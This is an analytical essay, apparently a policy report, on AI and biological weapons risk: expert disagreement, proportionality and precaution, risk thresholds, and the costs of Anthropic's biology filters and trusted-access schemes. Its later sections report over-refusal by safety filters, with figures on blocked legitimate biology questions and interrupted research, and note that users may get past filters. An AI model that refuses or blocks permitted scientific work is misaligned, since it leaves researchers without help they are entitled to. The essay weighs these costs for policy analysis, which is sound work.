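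Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur in Paris, thought scientists could have achieved the same results without AI in every example he had seen from Anthropic. But he also thought AI put the methods within reach of more people, and he called the risk of entirely new ways to increase virulence "very real". A virologist has little to gain from alarm about virology, and his assessment of Anthropic's examples suggests that he wasn't looking for reasons to worry.

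### How independent the other believers are

Chatbots, effective altruists and AI companies had no influence on the people who negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he warned that they might cause global epidemics. The belief that these weapons deserve a separate ban is therefore at least half a century old, and it included a fear of uncontrolled spread from the beginning. But the treaty is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nixon's government also thought biological weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear ones, and states tend to ban first what they can most easily give up. The treaty's negotiators also had no view on whether software would help an attacker.

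The US National Academies studied AI and biology because Biden's executive order told the Department of Defense to commission the work, so their choice of subject is not separate evidence that the risk deserves attention. The committee's findings are independent evidence, though. It could have confirmed the government's fears, but it concluded that the design tools of early 2025 could not create a new virus.

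American administrations of both parties have acted on the risk. The second Trump administration revoked Biden's order and cut his biosecurity staff, so deference to Biden's advisers can't explain why it kept biosecurity in its AI Action Plan. Wain-Hobson's *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm* describes a further step the administration took in the summer of 2026, a policy that stops high-risk research in the life sciences and, by his account, bars scientists from turning AI-assisted designs into real pathogens. The two administrations' judgments are not wholly independent, however, because two of the three former officials behind the *Washington Post* story had worked for both, and the same companies brief whoever is in office.

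The commercial and social explanations fit China least well. In September 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI safety framework that warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design, make or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its drafters didn't work for Open Philanthropy and had no reason to protect American companies from open competitors. They had probably read the same Western papers as everyone else, so they didn't discover the risk independently. The framework also lists the three kinds of weapon together, which supports concern about weapons of mass destruction more than separate rules for biology.

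Other people who take the risk seriously came to the subject through public health. Ashish Jha, who coordinated Biden's response to COVID-19, told Axios that "a very small tweak" is enough to turn a virus that delivers a gene therapy into something much more harmful. He knows pandemics well, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the fact that few computer-designed viruses work. The same article reports that experts hotly debate the size of the risk.

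Together, these witnesses provide fairly good evidence that biological weapons are unusually dangerous and that governments with very different politics take them seriously. They provide far weaker evidence that AI makes an attack much more likely, because most of them took that claim from the same few papers and companies.

### Biologists who are not worried

Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes at length from an essay by Claus Wilke, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin who designs viruses and proteins computationally and evaluates AI tools for that work. Wilke accepts that somebody may one day cause some harm with an AI-designed agent. He compares it to a fertiliser bomb in a shopping mall, with a toll in the hundreds or perhaps the low thousands. He is "quite confident" that an attack that kills millions is nothing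 to worry about for at least a few decades.

Wilke's main reason is that viruses generally face a trade-off between how deadly they are and how easily they spread. Common seasonal flu infects the upper airways, so it passes easily between people and is usually mild. The H5N1 bird flu infects the lower lungs, which makes it more severe and limits its spread. Nobody has done the basic science needed to make a virus as severe as H5N1 that spreads as easily as seasonal flu, and he calls the belief that AI could work this out without long and expensive experiments "religion". He also blames the incentives of writers, rather than those of companies, because frightening people sells newsletter subscriptions.

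This is a strong objection to stories in which a superhuman AI invents the perfect plague, but a weaker one to concern about biological misuse. The trade-off has exceptions, such as smallpox, which killed about three in ten of the people it infected and still spread across the world. Wilke is discussing newly designed viruses, whereas much of the worry about chatbots concerns agents that already exist. He also thinks COVID-19 was close to the ideal virus for causing death and illness worldwide, so a designed virus could hardly do more damage. But if Ord's count is right, COVID-19 killed more than 25 million people. The argument from severity therefore still holds, provided an attack on that scale is possible.

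A War on the Rocks essay names Wilke and David Bellamy, another AI expert who has worked on designing synthetic viruses, among biologists whose dismissiveness, it argues, breeds complacency. The essay accepts much of what they say and disagrees mainly about how fast the technology will progress. In the related task of designing proteins that bind to a target, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. That progress makes the forecast of "a few decades" look overconfident, though a protein that binds to its target is still very far from a working pathogen.

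Wain-Hobson is harder to classify. A virologist, he has spent years warning about dangerous experiments on viruses, and he has little patience with colleagues who dismiss the danger. Yet when Allison Berke of RAND answered "sure" when asked whether AI could start a pandemic, he asked how she could know. The Stanford model was trained on 14,266 genomes of one group of bacterial viruses, and there is far less data on the changes that would matter in an attack. Of the 285 genomes the team built, 16 worked, and he asks whether that was a success for AI or, given the 269 that didn't, a failure.

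Anthropic writes that it understands why one might be sceptical of putting biology first. It finds it "striking—but not necessarily intuitive" that every laboratory's framework mentions biology, given that chatbots are general-purpose and could be misused in many other ways. This concession suggests that Anthropic is not trying only to frighten people, although a company trying to sound reasonable would also have made it.

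### Telling fear from sound judgement

A frightened official and a careful one may support the same rule today. They should respond differently to new information.

| What to observe | If fear is driving policy | If sound judgement is driving it |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a reassuring trial | Safeguards stay as they are, whatever the result | Safeguards ease, or developers explain why the result doesn't apply |
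| Errors in forecasts | Nearly all on the side of alarm | In both directions |
| Where money goes | To the most frightening story | To measures that also work against likelier threats |
| Claims about capability | Rest on private tests and retold anecdotes | Survive checks by outsiders with no stake |

The record so far is mixed. Forecasters underestimated the models' test scores and overestimated the novices' laboratory work, which looks more like ordinary error than panic. There is less evidence on how developers respond to reassuring trials. They can fairly object that Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and that newer ones are better. But if a laboratory trial takes so long that its models are always out of date, developers could use the same objection to reject every result. They could avoid this by saying before a trial begins what outcome would lead them to relax a safeguard.

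Waiting to see whether an attack happens will do very little to settle the question. If the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, the median expert estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, there is a 97% chance of going ten years without one. If the risk is five times higher, at 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. A decade without such an epidemic would fit both estimates almost equally well. For the same reason, the absence of one since the 2014 paper on "myths" is only weak evidence that the paper was right.

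Investigating records of real misuse properly could tell people more. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thought it impossible to tell from Anthropic's account whether the five cases had any connection to a state weapons programme. Wain-Hobson said he would want to see each researcher's publications, the institution and its affiliations, the source of funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Governments could find out much of this. If they found weapons work behind even one of the five cases, it would be hard to argue that the fear is baseless. If all five turned out to be ordinary researchers getting around a regional block, Anthropic's most vivid evidence would be much weaker.

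The two camps disagree less about spending than their language suggests. Wilke's list of what protects people from deadly viruses includes surveillance, vaccination, faster vaccine development, new antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air, and RAND's researchers recommend several of the same measures. A clear-thinking government would fund these measures whether or not it believed Casagrande.

The sceptics also need tests of their view. The National Academies' committee named one in advance: a model that can predictably generate a new working virus. Wilke estimates "a few decades" but doesn't say what would shorten that estimate. Before a laboratory next builds several hundred AI-designed genomes, he and Guerra could each write down how many they expect to work and how many working genomes would change their minds.

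## What proportionality means when there are many hazards

A government that takes biological misuse seriously must still decide how much to give up to protect against it, because the same money and staff could reduce other dangers. Lawyers judge such decisions by proportionality, which requires that a measure suit its aim, restrict people no more than necessary and have benefits that justify its burdens.

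### The three-step test

European judges often rely on a test from the Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a case about a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. Under that judgment, public authorities may prohibit an economic activity only if the ban is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. If several measures would work, they must choose the least onerous, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. *Principle of Proportionality*, an encyclopedia entry on European law, quotes almost the same words from a 1989 judgment about charges on businesses, so the test applies to charges as well as bans.

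ACA-Europe's *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from an association of administrative courts, divides the test into suitability, necessity and a final balancing of benefit against harm. A filter that stops a chatbot from answering certain questions about dangerous viruses is suitable only if it makes an attack less likely, which is doubtful if a free, downloadable model gives the same answers. It is unnecessary if letting vetted virologists past the filter would protect the public equally well. It fails the balancing step if the harm it does to research outweighs the harm it prevents, even when no less restrictive measure would work.

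A measure fails the necessity step only if a less restrictive one would work equally well. Suppose the full filter would stop 40% of attempts and the version with vetted access would stop 35%. The full filter passes the necessity step because the less restrictive version protects people less. At the balancing step, though, its defenders have to show that the extra five percentage points justify shutting out every virologist.

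In practice the test is lenient. The Court upheld the hormone ban and held that it would overturn a policy choice of that kind only if the measure was manifestly inappropriate. A measure that the Court upholds may therefore still be a poor one. The test binds public authorities but not a company that designs its own filter, though the company can usefully ask the same questions.

The three steps assess a measure only against its own aim. A rule on biological misuse could pass all three while the government neglected a worse danger that would have been cheaper to reduce.

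### Treating like cases alike

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) partly fills this gap. It covers threats to health and the environment that science can't yet fully assess, so it has no legal force for AI and weapons, but its reasoning applies to them too. Besides proportionality, the Commission calls for measures that treat comparable situations alike, are consistent with earlier measures in similar cases, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and change as the science does.

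Its consistency rule is the most useful for a government that faces many hazards. Where the data on a risk are incomplete, the Commission wants precautions "comparable in nature and scope" to those in equivalent areas where the data are complete. A government could apply this to made-to-order DNA by looking at its controls on radioactive sources or explosive chemicals. If it already requires sellers of those materials to check their customers, it can hardly call the same duty excessive for DNA sellers. A government that demands far more of DNA sellers should be able to name the difference that justifies this.

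Consistency allows different rules for different hazards. The Commission's principle of non-discrimination forbids treating similar situations differently, or different situations the same way, without objective grounds. A company that applied identical filters to questions about smallpox and questions about fireworks would be treating at least one of them disproportionately.

The Commission's definition of proportionality measures a precaution against the level of protection that the authorities have chosen. This is a weakness, because a government could choose an extremely high level and then call almost any restriction proportionate. The Commission limits this by ruling out measures that aim at zero risk. Its consistency rule limits it further, because a government that insists on near-perfect safety from engineered viruses would have to explain why it accepts much less safety from chemical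 plants.

The Commission also keeps a precaution in place for as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk seems too high, with authorities reviewing it as results arrive. This suits AI better than a fixed expiry date would, because a laboratory trial might settle an important point in six months, or nobody might run one for three years.

### Precaution at any price

The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a serious threat before science has fully established it. Critics argue that the principle is either trivial or self-defeating. On a weak reading, it requires only that uncertainty not be an excuse for doing nothing, which hardly anybody disputes. On a strong reading, it requires precautions against any serious and plausible danger, but precautions have dangers of their own, so the principle also rules out the precautions it requires.

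The philosopher Daniel Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, tries to escape the dilemma by defining proportionality more exactly. Every use of the principle, on his account, combines a type of harm, a standard of evidence and a recommended precaution, and people can adjust all three to fit the case. He then adds two requirements:

- **Consistency:** the rule that justifies a precaution must not also condemn it.
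- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass, people should prefer the less costly.

Steel's "consistency" differs from the Commission's because it compares a precaution with its own justification and leaves other hazards aside. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, gives a version of the principle that Steel favours, which says that people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to lead to a catastrophe.

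That rule supports a ban on all AI models trained on biological data, because such a model could plausibly help someone cause a pandemic. But the ban could also plausibly delay a vaccine in a natural pandemic, and that delay could be catastrophic too, so the same rule counts against the ban and it fails Steel's test. Screening DNA orders passes much more easily, because it is hard to describe how checking a customer's identity could plausibly lead to a catastrophe.

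Steel's requirement rules out taking precautions without regard to their downsides, including by considering only the worst outcome. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, defends choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only when nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, taking it sacrifices very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel objects that almost any rule would recommend the precaution under these conditions. Few AI safeguards meet them anyway. A chatbot filter, for example, can't guarantee that there will be no attack, because an attacker might never use a chatbot.

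Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* raises two doubts that apply directly to AI. The first is that Steel leaves "catastrophe" vague, so people can apply the rule confidently only to examples they already agree about. Whether the ban above passes or fails, for instance, depends on whether a six-month delay to a vaccine is a catastrophe.

Manson also worries that Steel's approach may count the same harm two or three times, because it requires caution from the scientists who assess a technology, the government that chooses the rules and the regulator who applies them. Suppose a tester doubles an estimate of a model's danger to be safe, the developer doubles it again when setting a threshold, and a regulator doubles it a third time. The final rule treats the model as eight times as dangerous as the evidence suggests, though each of the three may think they added only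 a modest margin. The remedy is to estimate the danger without a safety margin, then add caution once, where others can see it.

### Ranking hazards by expected harm

Neither the legal test nor Steel's determines which hazard a government should spend money on first. The obvious method is to rank hazards by expected deaths.

Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, and a safeguard that halves the added risk would save an expected 500 lives a year. If a more common hazard kills 200 people a year, a safeguard that costs the same and halves those deaths would save 100, so the biological safeguard clearly comes first.

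If AI raises the chance by only 0.01 points, the biological safeguard saves 50 lives and the order reverses.

| Rise in the yearly chance of attack | Expected deaths added | Lives saved by the biological safeguard | Lives saved by the other safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.02 percentage points | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 100 | 50 | 100 |

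The two safeguards are equally good at 0.02 points, or one extra attack every 5,000 years. Nobody will ever be able to tell from the record of attacks whether the true figure is above or below 0.02 points, since decades without an attack would fit either case. Expert judgement isn't precise enough either. A fivefold error would reduce 0.1 points to the break-even figure, and Righetti's range for the yearly chance of a lone-actor epidemic with capable AI is 0.15% to 13%, a spread of more than eightyfold.

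A strict believer in expected value would say that if nobody knows which figure is right, the government should average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Someone who thinks the two figures equally likely would use 0.055 points, at which the biological safeguard saves 275 lives. That safeguard still ranks first as long as the higher figure has more than a 1 in 9 chance of being right.

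The answer is correct as arithmetic, and it means that a government doesn't need to know the exact figure before acting. But it depends on the 1 in 9, which nobody can measure either. It also lets the most alarming estimate dominate. If one of twenty advisers believed the figure was 1 percentage point and the rest believed it was 0.01, the average would be about 0.06, and most of that would come from the one adviser. A government that uses averages therefore needs good reasons for including the highest estimates, because they will largely decide the result.

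### Industrial limits on large accidents

Regulators of dangerous industries have faced a similar problem for decades, because very large accidents are too rare to count. Many regulators set limits on how often an accident of a given size may happen. They often draw these limits on an F/N diagram, which plots the yearly frequency of accidents (F) against the number of people they kill (N).

Some limits are much stricter about large accidents. For hazardous plants, the Netherlands long used a guideline that the yearly chance of an accident killing N or more people should stay below 0.001/N².

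| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly chance | Expected deaths a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

The Dutch rule requires an accident that kills a hundred times as many people to be ten thousand times as rare. The expected toll it tolerates from accidents with 1,000 deaths is therefore a hundredth of what it tolerates from accidents with ten. British practice has come closer to giving a death the same weight whatever the size of the accident. It has treated a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable. That limit is usually extended by requiring an accident ten times as large to be ten times as rare, which keeps the expected toll the same.

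The stricter limits reflect risk aversion. In Boyer's example, a risk-averse person would rather lose $1 for certain than face equal chances of losing or gaining $1,000, even though the gamble costs nothing on average. Boyer regrets that Steel doesn't explain how precaution relates to risk aversion.

In the ranking example, even a little aversion would be enough to put biology first at both figures. At 0.01 points the biological safeguard saves 50 lives and the other saves 100, so a government would only have to give deaths in a mass attack more than twice the weight of other deaths. Taken literally, the Dutch formula gives each death in a million-death attack 100,000 times the weight of a death in an accident that kills ten.

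If a disease killed a million people in a few months, it would overwhelm hospitals and could bring down a government, and the disorder would kill more people. These further deaths are a reason to give large disasters some extra weight, but an analyst can include them in the expected toll instead. Any extra weight on top of that would count the same deaths twice. It would also require people threatened by a more common hazard to accept a greater risk because they would die separately, which is hard to justify to them.

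The industrial limits also can't simply be extended to AI. Even the neutral British line would allow an event with a million deaths only once in 100 million years. Both figures in the example, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year, are at least ten thousand times that limit. The government could therefore conclude that the risk was intolerable without knowing which figure was right, but it still wouldn't know which safeguard to buy. The limits were also meant for a single site that a regulator can refuse to license. Natural pandemics exceed them too, and regulators can't prevent those by refusing a licence.

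### Risk thresholds for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how a similar approach might work for AI developers. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold directly limits the likelihood of a given amount of harm. For example, it might require that releasing a model not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than a stated amount.

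The main advantage is a common unit for comparing risks. A developer that sets one capability threshold for hacking and another for virology cannot tell whether the two allow the same amount of danger. If it expresses both in expected deaths or dollars of damage, it can set them at the same level or explain why it didn't. Koessler and colleagues also criticise developers for looking mostly at whether a model could cause a disaster and too little at how likely that is.

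One proposal is that developers, or preferably regulators, first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then trace the steps from a model's abilities to the harm and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers can check directly whether a model has reached it. If regulators decided that AI may add at most 0.02 points to the yearly chance of the attack in the example, analysts would work out how much laboratory help would reach that limit. The developer would then strengthen its safeguards before a model could give that much help.

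Other industries offer little guidance on where to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues report that the yearly chance regulators accept of an accident killing 1,000 people varies by a factor of 100,000, from 1 in a million for moving dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Regulators seem mostly to have copied one another, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

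Many industries set two limits on risk. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, companies must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Because of the word "grossly", a company can't refuse a safeguard merely because it costs slightly more than it saves. Critics find the standard vague and blame it for excessive caution. Still, it is close to the last step of the legal test, with an explicit preference for erring on the side of safety.

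The way regulators divide risks into categories also affects how strict the limits are. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same as the old total. If a developer sets a separate limit for biology, it should be a share of an overall limit, because otherwise each new category raises the total risk the developer may create.

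Even with a threshold, the decision in the ranking example depends on an estimate that nobody can make precisely. The biological risk is five times the 0.02 limit if it is 0.1 points, and half the limit if it is 0.01 points. But setting the limit before anyone knows the result makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever it found is fine. Whoever sets the limit must also choose whether it applies to the best estimate or to the top of the range, which would stop many more models.

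Koessler and colleagues admit that a company facing such a limit has a reason to produce low estimates, and they suggest that outside assessors each estimate a separate step of the attack. They also warn against a baseline that includes the models rivals are about to release. If every developer counts only the risk its model adds to that baseline, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. They conclude that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions and help to set capability thresholds, but shouldn't decide anything alone.

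### Tiny chances of vast harm

One objection to multiplying probability by harm is that it can give great weight to claims that have no evidence behind them. Suppose somebody claims, without evidence, that releasing a certain model has a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing human extinction. Among the 8 billion people alive today, that is less than one expected death. But if the calculation includes everyone who might live in the future, say 10¹⁶ people, it is a million expected deaths, and the claim outranks every hazard in the example. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

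European law requires evidence of a risk before regulators can weigh it. According to *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the case law of the Court of First Instance, the judges do not demand conclusive proof of a danger, but they reject measures that rest on "mere conjecture" without scientific verification. Authorities must first assess how probable and how serious the harm would be. Under this standard, the court in 2002 upheld a European ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, though the link to resistant infections in people was still uncertain. An unsupported claim about extinction would not meet the standard, but biological misuse probably would, since contagious agents exist, people have tried to use some of them as weapons, and researchers have measured some of what AI adds to the risk.

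Another reply is to ignore any probability below a fixed cut-off, which is simple, but people can get round it by dividing a risk into pieces. If the cut-off is 1 in 100,000 and a thousand separate model releases each add a 1 in a million chance of disaster, every release falls below it. Together they add about 1 in 1,000, the higher figure in the ranking example. Steel also points out that although a cut-off excludes far-fetched dangers, when a precaution's own side effects are likely enough to pass it, the principle again supports both taking and rejecting the precaution.

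Releasing a model might cause extinction by some remote route, but withholding it might too, by leaving people without a defence they turn out to need. When nobody has evidence that one is more likely than the other, these remote possibilities give no reason to release or withhold the model. This argument works against pure speculation, but it fails once the evidence favours one side, as it does for the detailed pathways that biosecurity researchers study.

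The death tolls of epidemics are so heavy-tailed that the largest epidemics account for most of the deaths. This gives little support to people who hope that enormous harms are too unlikely, compared with moderate ones, to add much to the total harm.

The most convincing reply is that the case for taking biological misuse seriously doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 adds up to about 5% over fifty years, and 1 in 10,000 to about 0.5%. People insure their houses against risks of that order. Koessler and colleagues note that the British nuclear regulator considers a plant's risk unacceptable once the yearly chance of killing a member of the public reaches 1 in 10,000. The objection has little force against an argument about a million deaths, though it does damage arguments that depend on extinction and future generations.

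### Comparing measures instead of hazards

A government can misspend its budget by following even an accurate ranking of hazards, because safeguards against the same hazard overlap. If biology adds 1,000 expected deaths and each safeguard halves the deaths that remain, the first saves 500 lives, the second 250 and the third 125. The fourth saves only about 63. For the same money, a first safeguard against the more common hazard, which adds 200 expected deaths, would save 100. Even at the higher estimate for biology, the government should switch to the more common hazard after the third safeguard.

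The size of a hazard is also a poor guide to how much any particular organisation can do to reduce it. Another filter on a chatbot would probably add little protection against nuclear weapons, for example, because uranium is so hard to get. The right comparison is between how much each measure adds to existing protection. Koessler and colleagues make the related point that increases in risk should be measured in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

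Comparing hazards also hides the value of measures that work against several at once. Protecting a model's weights from theft helps prevent every kind of misuse that the developer's safeguards would have blocked. A budget that lists cleaner indoor air only under "biological attack" leaves out its benefit against ordinary flu.

Suppose cleaner air costs as much as either safeguard in the ranking example, prevents a fifth of the deaths that AI adds through biological attack, and saves another 90 people a year from natural infections.

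| Measure | Lives saved if AI adds 0.01 points | Lives saved if AI adds 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard against biological misuse | 50 | 500 |
| Safeguard against the commoner hazard | 100 | 100 |
| Cleaner indoor air | 110 | 290 |

Cleaner air is the best choice at the lower figure and the second best at the higher one. It beats the specialised biological safeguard whenever AI adds less than 0.03 points, and its value depends much less on the number that nobody can measure. A ranking of hazards would not show this, because it leaves out measures such as cleaner air.

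The best choice in the table depends on what a government wants. A government that wants the best result in the worst case would choose cleaner air, which saves at least 110 people. A government that wants to avoid falling far short of what it could have achieved would choose the biological safeguard, which saves at most 60 fewer people than the best option, while cleaner air could save 210 fewer. Steel points out that people have proposed both rules as readings of the precautionary principle, even though the two often conflict. Choosing between them is a political decision, but it is now a decision between measures that somebody could carry out. The comparison assumes that all three measures cost the same, which real safeguards almost never do.

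## What the special measures cost

The AI companies and governments that choose the measures against biological misuse bear only part of the burden. Chatbot users go without an answer when a filter blocks their question. DNA sellers pay for staff and software to check orders, and their customers may have to wait.

| Measure | What it restricts | Who bears most of the cost | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|
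| Automatic blocking of answers | What a chat model tells the public | People who ask about biology or medicine | Block help with weapons, allow ordinary research |
| Trusted access | Who may use the strongest biology abilities | Scientists outside the scheme | Vet people only for the most dangerous abilities |
| Leaving out viral data | What a design tool learns | Virologists and vaccine researchers | Leave out only the most dangerous viruses |
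| Limits on open release | Who may download a design tool | Academic laboratories | Restrict only tools that do badly on a safety test |
| Synthesis screening | Who may buy which DNA | DNA sellers, and customers who study pathogens | Question only orders that resemble a known danger |

### Blocking answers

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its strongest model for the general public, and deliberately blocked it from answering almost all biology questions. When the filter flags a question, a less capable model, now Claude Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the broad block let users outside biology have the model at once, while perfecting the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the filter caught harmless requests and that some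 sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that the filter learns from, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. People who ask about symptoms or laboratory results should notice the difference most.

The 85% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic has described it in two ways. In August, Anthropic said it was a fall in all biology-related fallbacks. By that measure, if the filter had caught 95% of biology questions at launch, it would still catch about 14% of them. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as a fall in false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions, which excludes research questions. Neither announcement gives the share of honest questions that the filter still blocks or the share of dangerous ones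 that it misses.

*Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of Anthropic's published tests, gives older, absolute refusal rates for all sensitive topics, not just biology. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests in these areas, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

Filters also use computing power. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that their classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. By January 2026, a redesigned version had cut the extra computing to about 1% and refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. Those figures predate Fable 5, whose filter is much broader, but they suggest that computing is now a small part of the burden.

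Even a good filter blocks far more legitimate questions than dangerous ones, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that one biology question in 100,000 comes from somebody planning an attack, and that a filter catches 95% of those questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of 10 million questions, it would block 95 dangerous ones and about 100,000 legitimate ones. The filter is worth using if each false refusal wastes a few minutes and answering one of the 95 would have led to an epidemic, but not if the attackers go elsewhere, for instance to a downloadable model.

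The harm from a false refusal depends on how much better the user's model is than the one they are switched to, so it grows as the best models improve. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%, so by that measure a user lost nothing by being switched. Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 52.6%. The true gap between the Fable models and Opus 5 may be larger, because Anthropic ran the Fable models with their filters on and Opus 5 did the biology tasks that the filters caught.

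The same gap also protects the public. Switching to Opus 5 hinders an attacker only if Opus 5 is worse at what the attacker needs, and then it is probably worse for an honest virologist too. The bird flu researcher whom Anthropic's filters blocked carried on with weaker models. If those models were good enough, the filter did little to hinder the researcher and would do little to hinder an attacker.

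Most of the evidence that these filters work comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that its ASL-3 protections proved feasible and that other companies have adopted similar bioweapon classifiers. But feasible means only that a company can run them without ruining its product. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the protections meet the company's own standard. The public version sensibly leaves out details that might help an attacker, but this means outsiders cannot check the whole argument. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own group, is less confident. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) warns that users may get past filters and that filters may block legitimate science at a high rate.

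### Whether few people need the dangerous parts

Defenders of these filters can argue that they burden few people, because hardly anyone needs the most dangerous parts of biology. Millions of people want to understand a blood test, but very few have a reason to ask how a virus might spread more easily.

Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, gives the opposing view in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. The information that goes into a bioweapon, she says, "is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine". Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse.

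A more recent example comes from Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic had it design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, including a protein from Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. At the typical rate, a scientist without access would have to test three to five times as many designs for each success. Work on a treatment for Nipah combines virology with molecular design, and Fable 5's filter covers both.

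The two sides are partly talking about different filters. Anthropic sorts biology questions into those that are clearly harmful, dual-use, very probably harmless but blocked as a safety margin, and clearly harmless. Blocking only the clearly harmful questions would hinder very little legitimate work. Most of the burden comes from restricting dual-use questions and those in the safety margin, and the August update mainly reduced the margin. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says that Fable 5, its leading public model, "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", so by the company's own account the claim that the restriction hinders little legitimate work was false for that model.

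The research time lost to a filter depends heavily on how many scientists it affects. Righetti counts 150,000 biologists with laboratory PhDs in a model of bioterrorism. If a filter took an hour a week from each of them for 48 weeks, the loss would be 7.2 million hours a year, about the work of 4,000 full-time scientists. If only one in a hundred needed the blocked material, the loss would equal the work of 40 scientists. Both figures are rough and leave out any discoveries the lost work would have produced.

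Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept interrupting them. His complaint covers cybersecurity as well as biology, and he speaks for software customers rather than virologists. Still, when a user moves to a less careful company's model, Anthropic can no longer detect any misuse, and a count of refusals would miss that loss.

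### Trusted access in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have trusted access schemes, which are meant to let professionals use what the filters block. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists and a Cyber Verification Program for people who defend computer systems.

In September 2026 biologists were much further behind in getting access. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its life sciences scheme, in partnership with the US government, and expected to open it to other scientists soon. Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations. Until the scheme grows, the filter applies in full to a vaccine researcher in Brazil or Kenya, however good their reasons.

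Security researchers can also do more without applying. Anyone may use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in software, though not to write code that exploits them. The model still passes some security tasks to Opus models, including test break-ins and searches for flaws in compiled programs (the form a computer runs). In biology, by contrast, Fable 5.1 helps the public with health and education but passes research and development to the weaker model.

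The difference has a technical reason. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, explains that looking for flaws in a compiled program is more often something an attacker does. A program's owner usually has its source code, the readable version that programmers write, while an outsider often has only the compiled version. What a user submits is therefore a clue to who they are. A virus's genome gives no such clue, because a vaccine designer and an attacker would submit the same sequence.

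Cyber filters are also easier to improve, because a model's hacking skill is easier to test. Jasper Götting of SecureBio points out that detecting a similar jump in a model's biology skill would typically need "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". On one benchmark that thezvi cites, the share of tasks that set off Anthropic's safety classifiers fell from 42% to 5% with Opus 5.

Vetting biologists may be easier in one respect. Amodei suggested in June that AI companies could "piggyback" on the protocols that drug companies already use for dangerous material. Drug companies have safety officers, licences and addresses. But their protocols control who handles a sample, so someone would have to extend them to cover what employees ask a chatbot.

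Checking credentials also does little against insiders. Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would have passed almost any such check. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk for this reason. Trusted access therefore needs monitoring after approval, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that monitoring gets harder as access widens.

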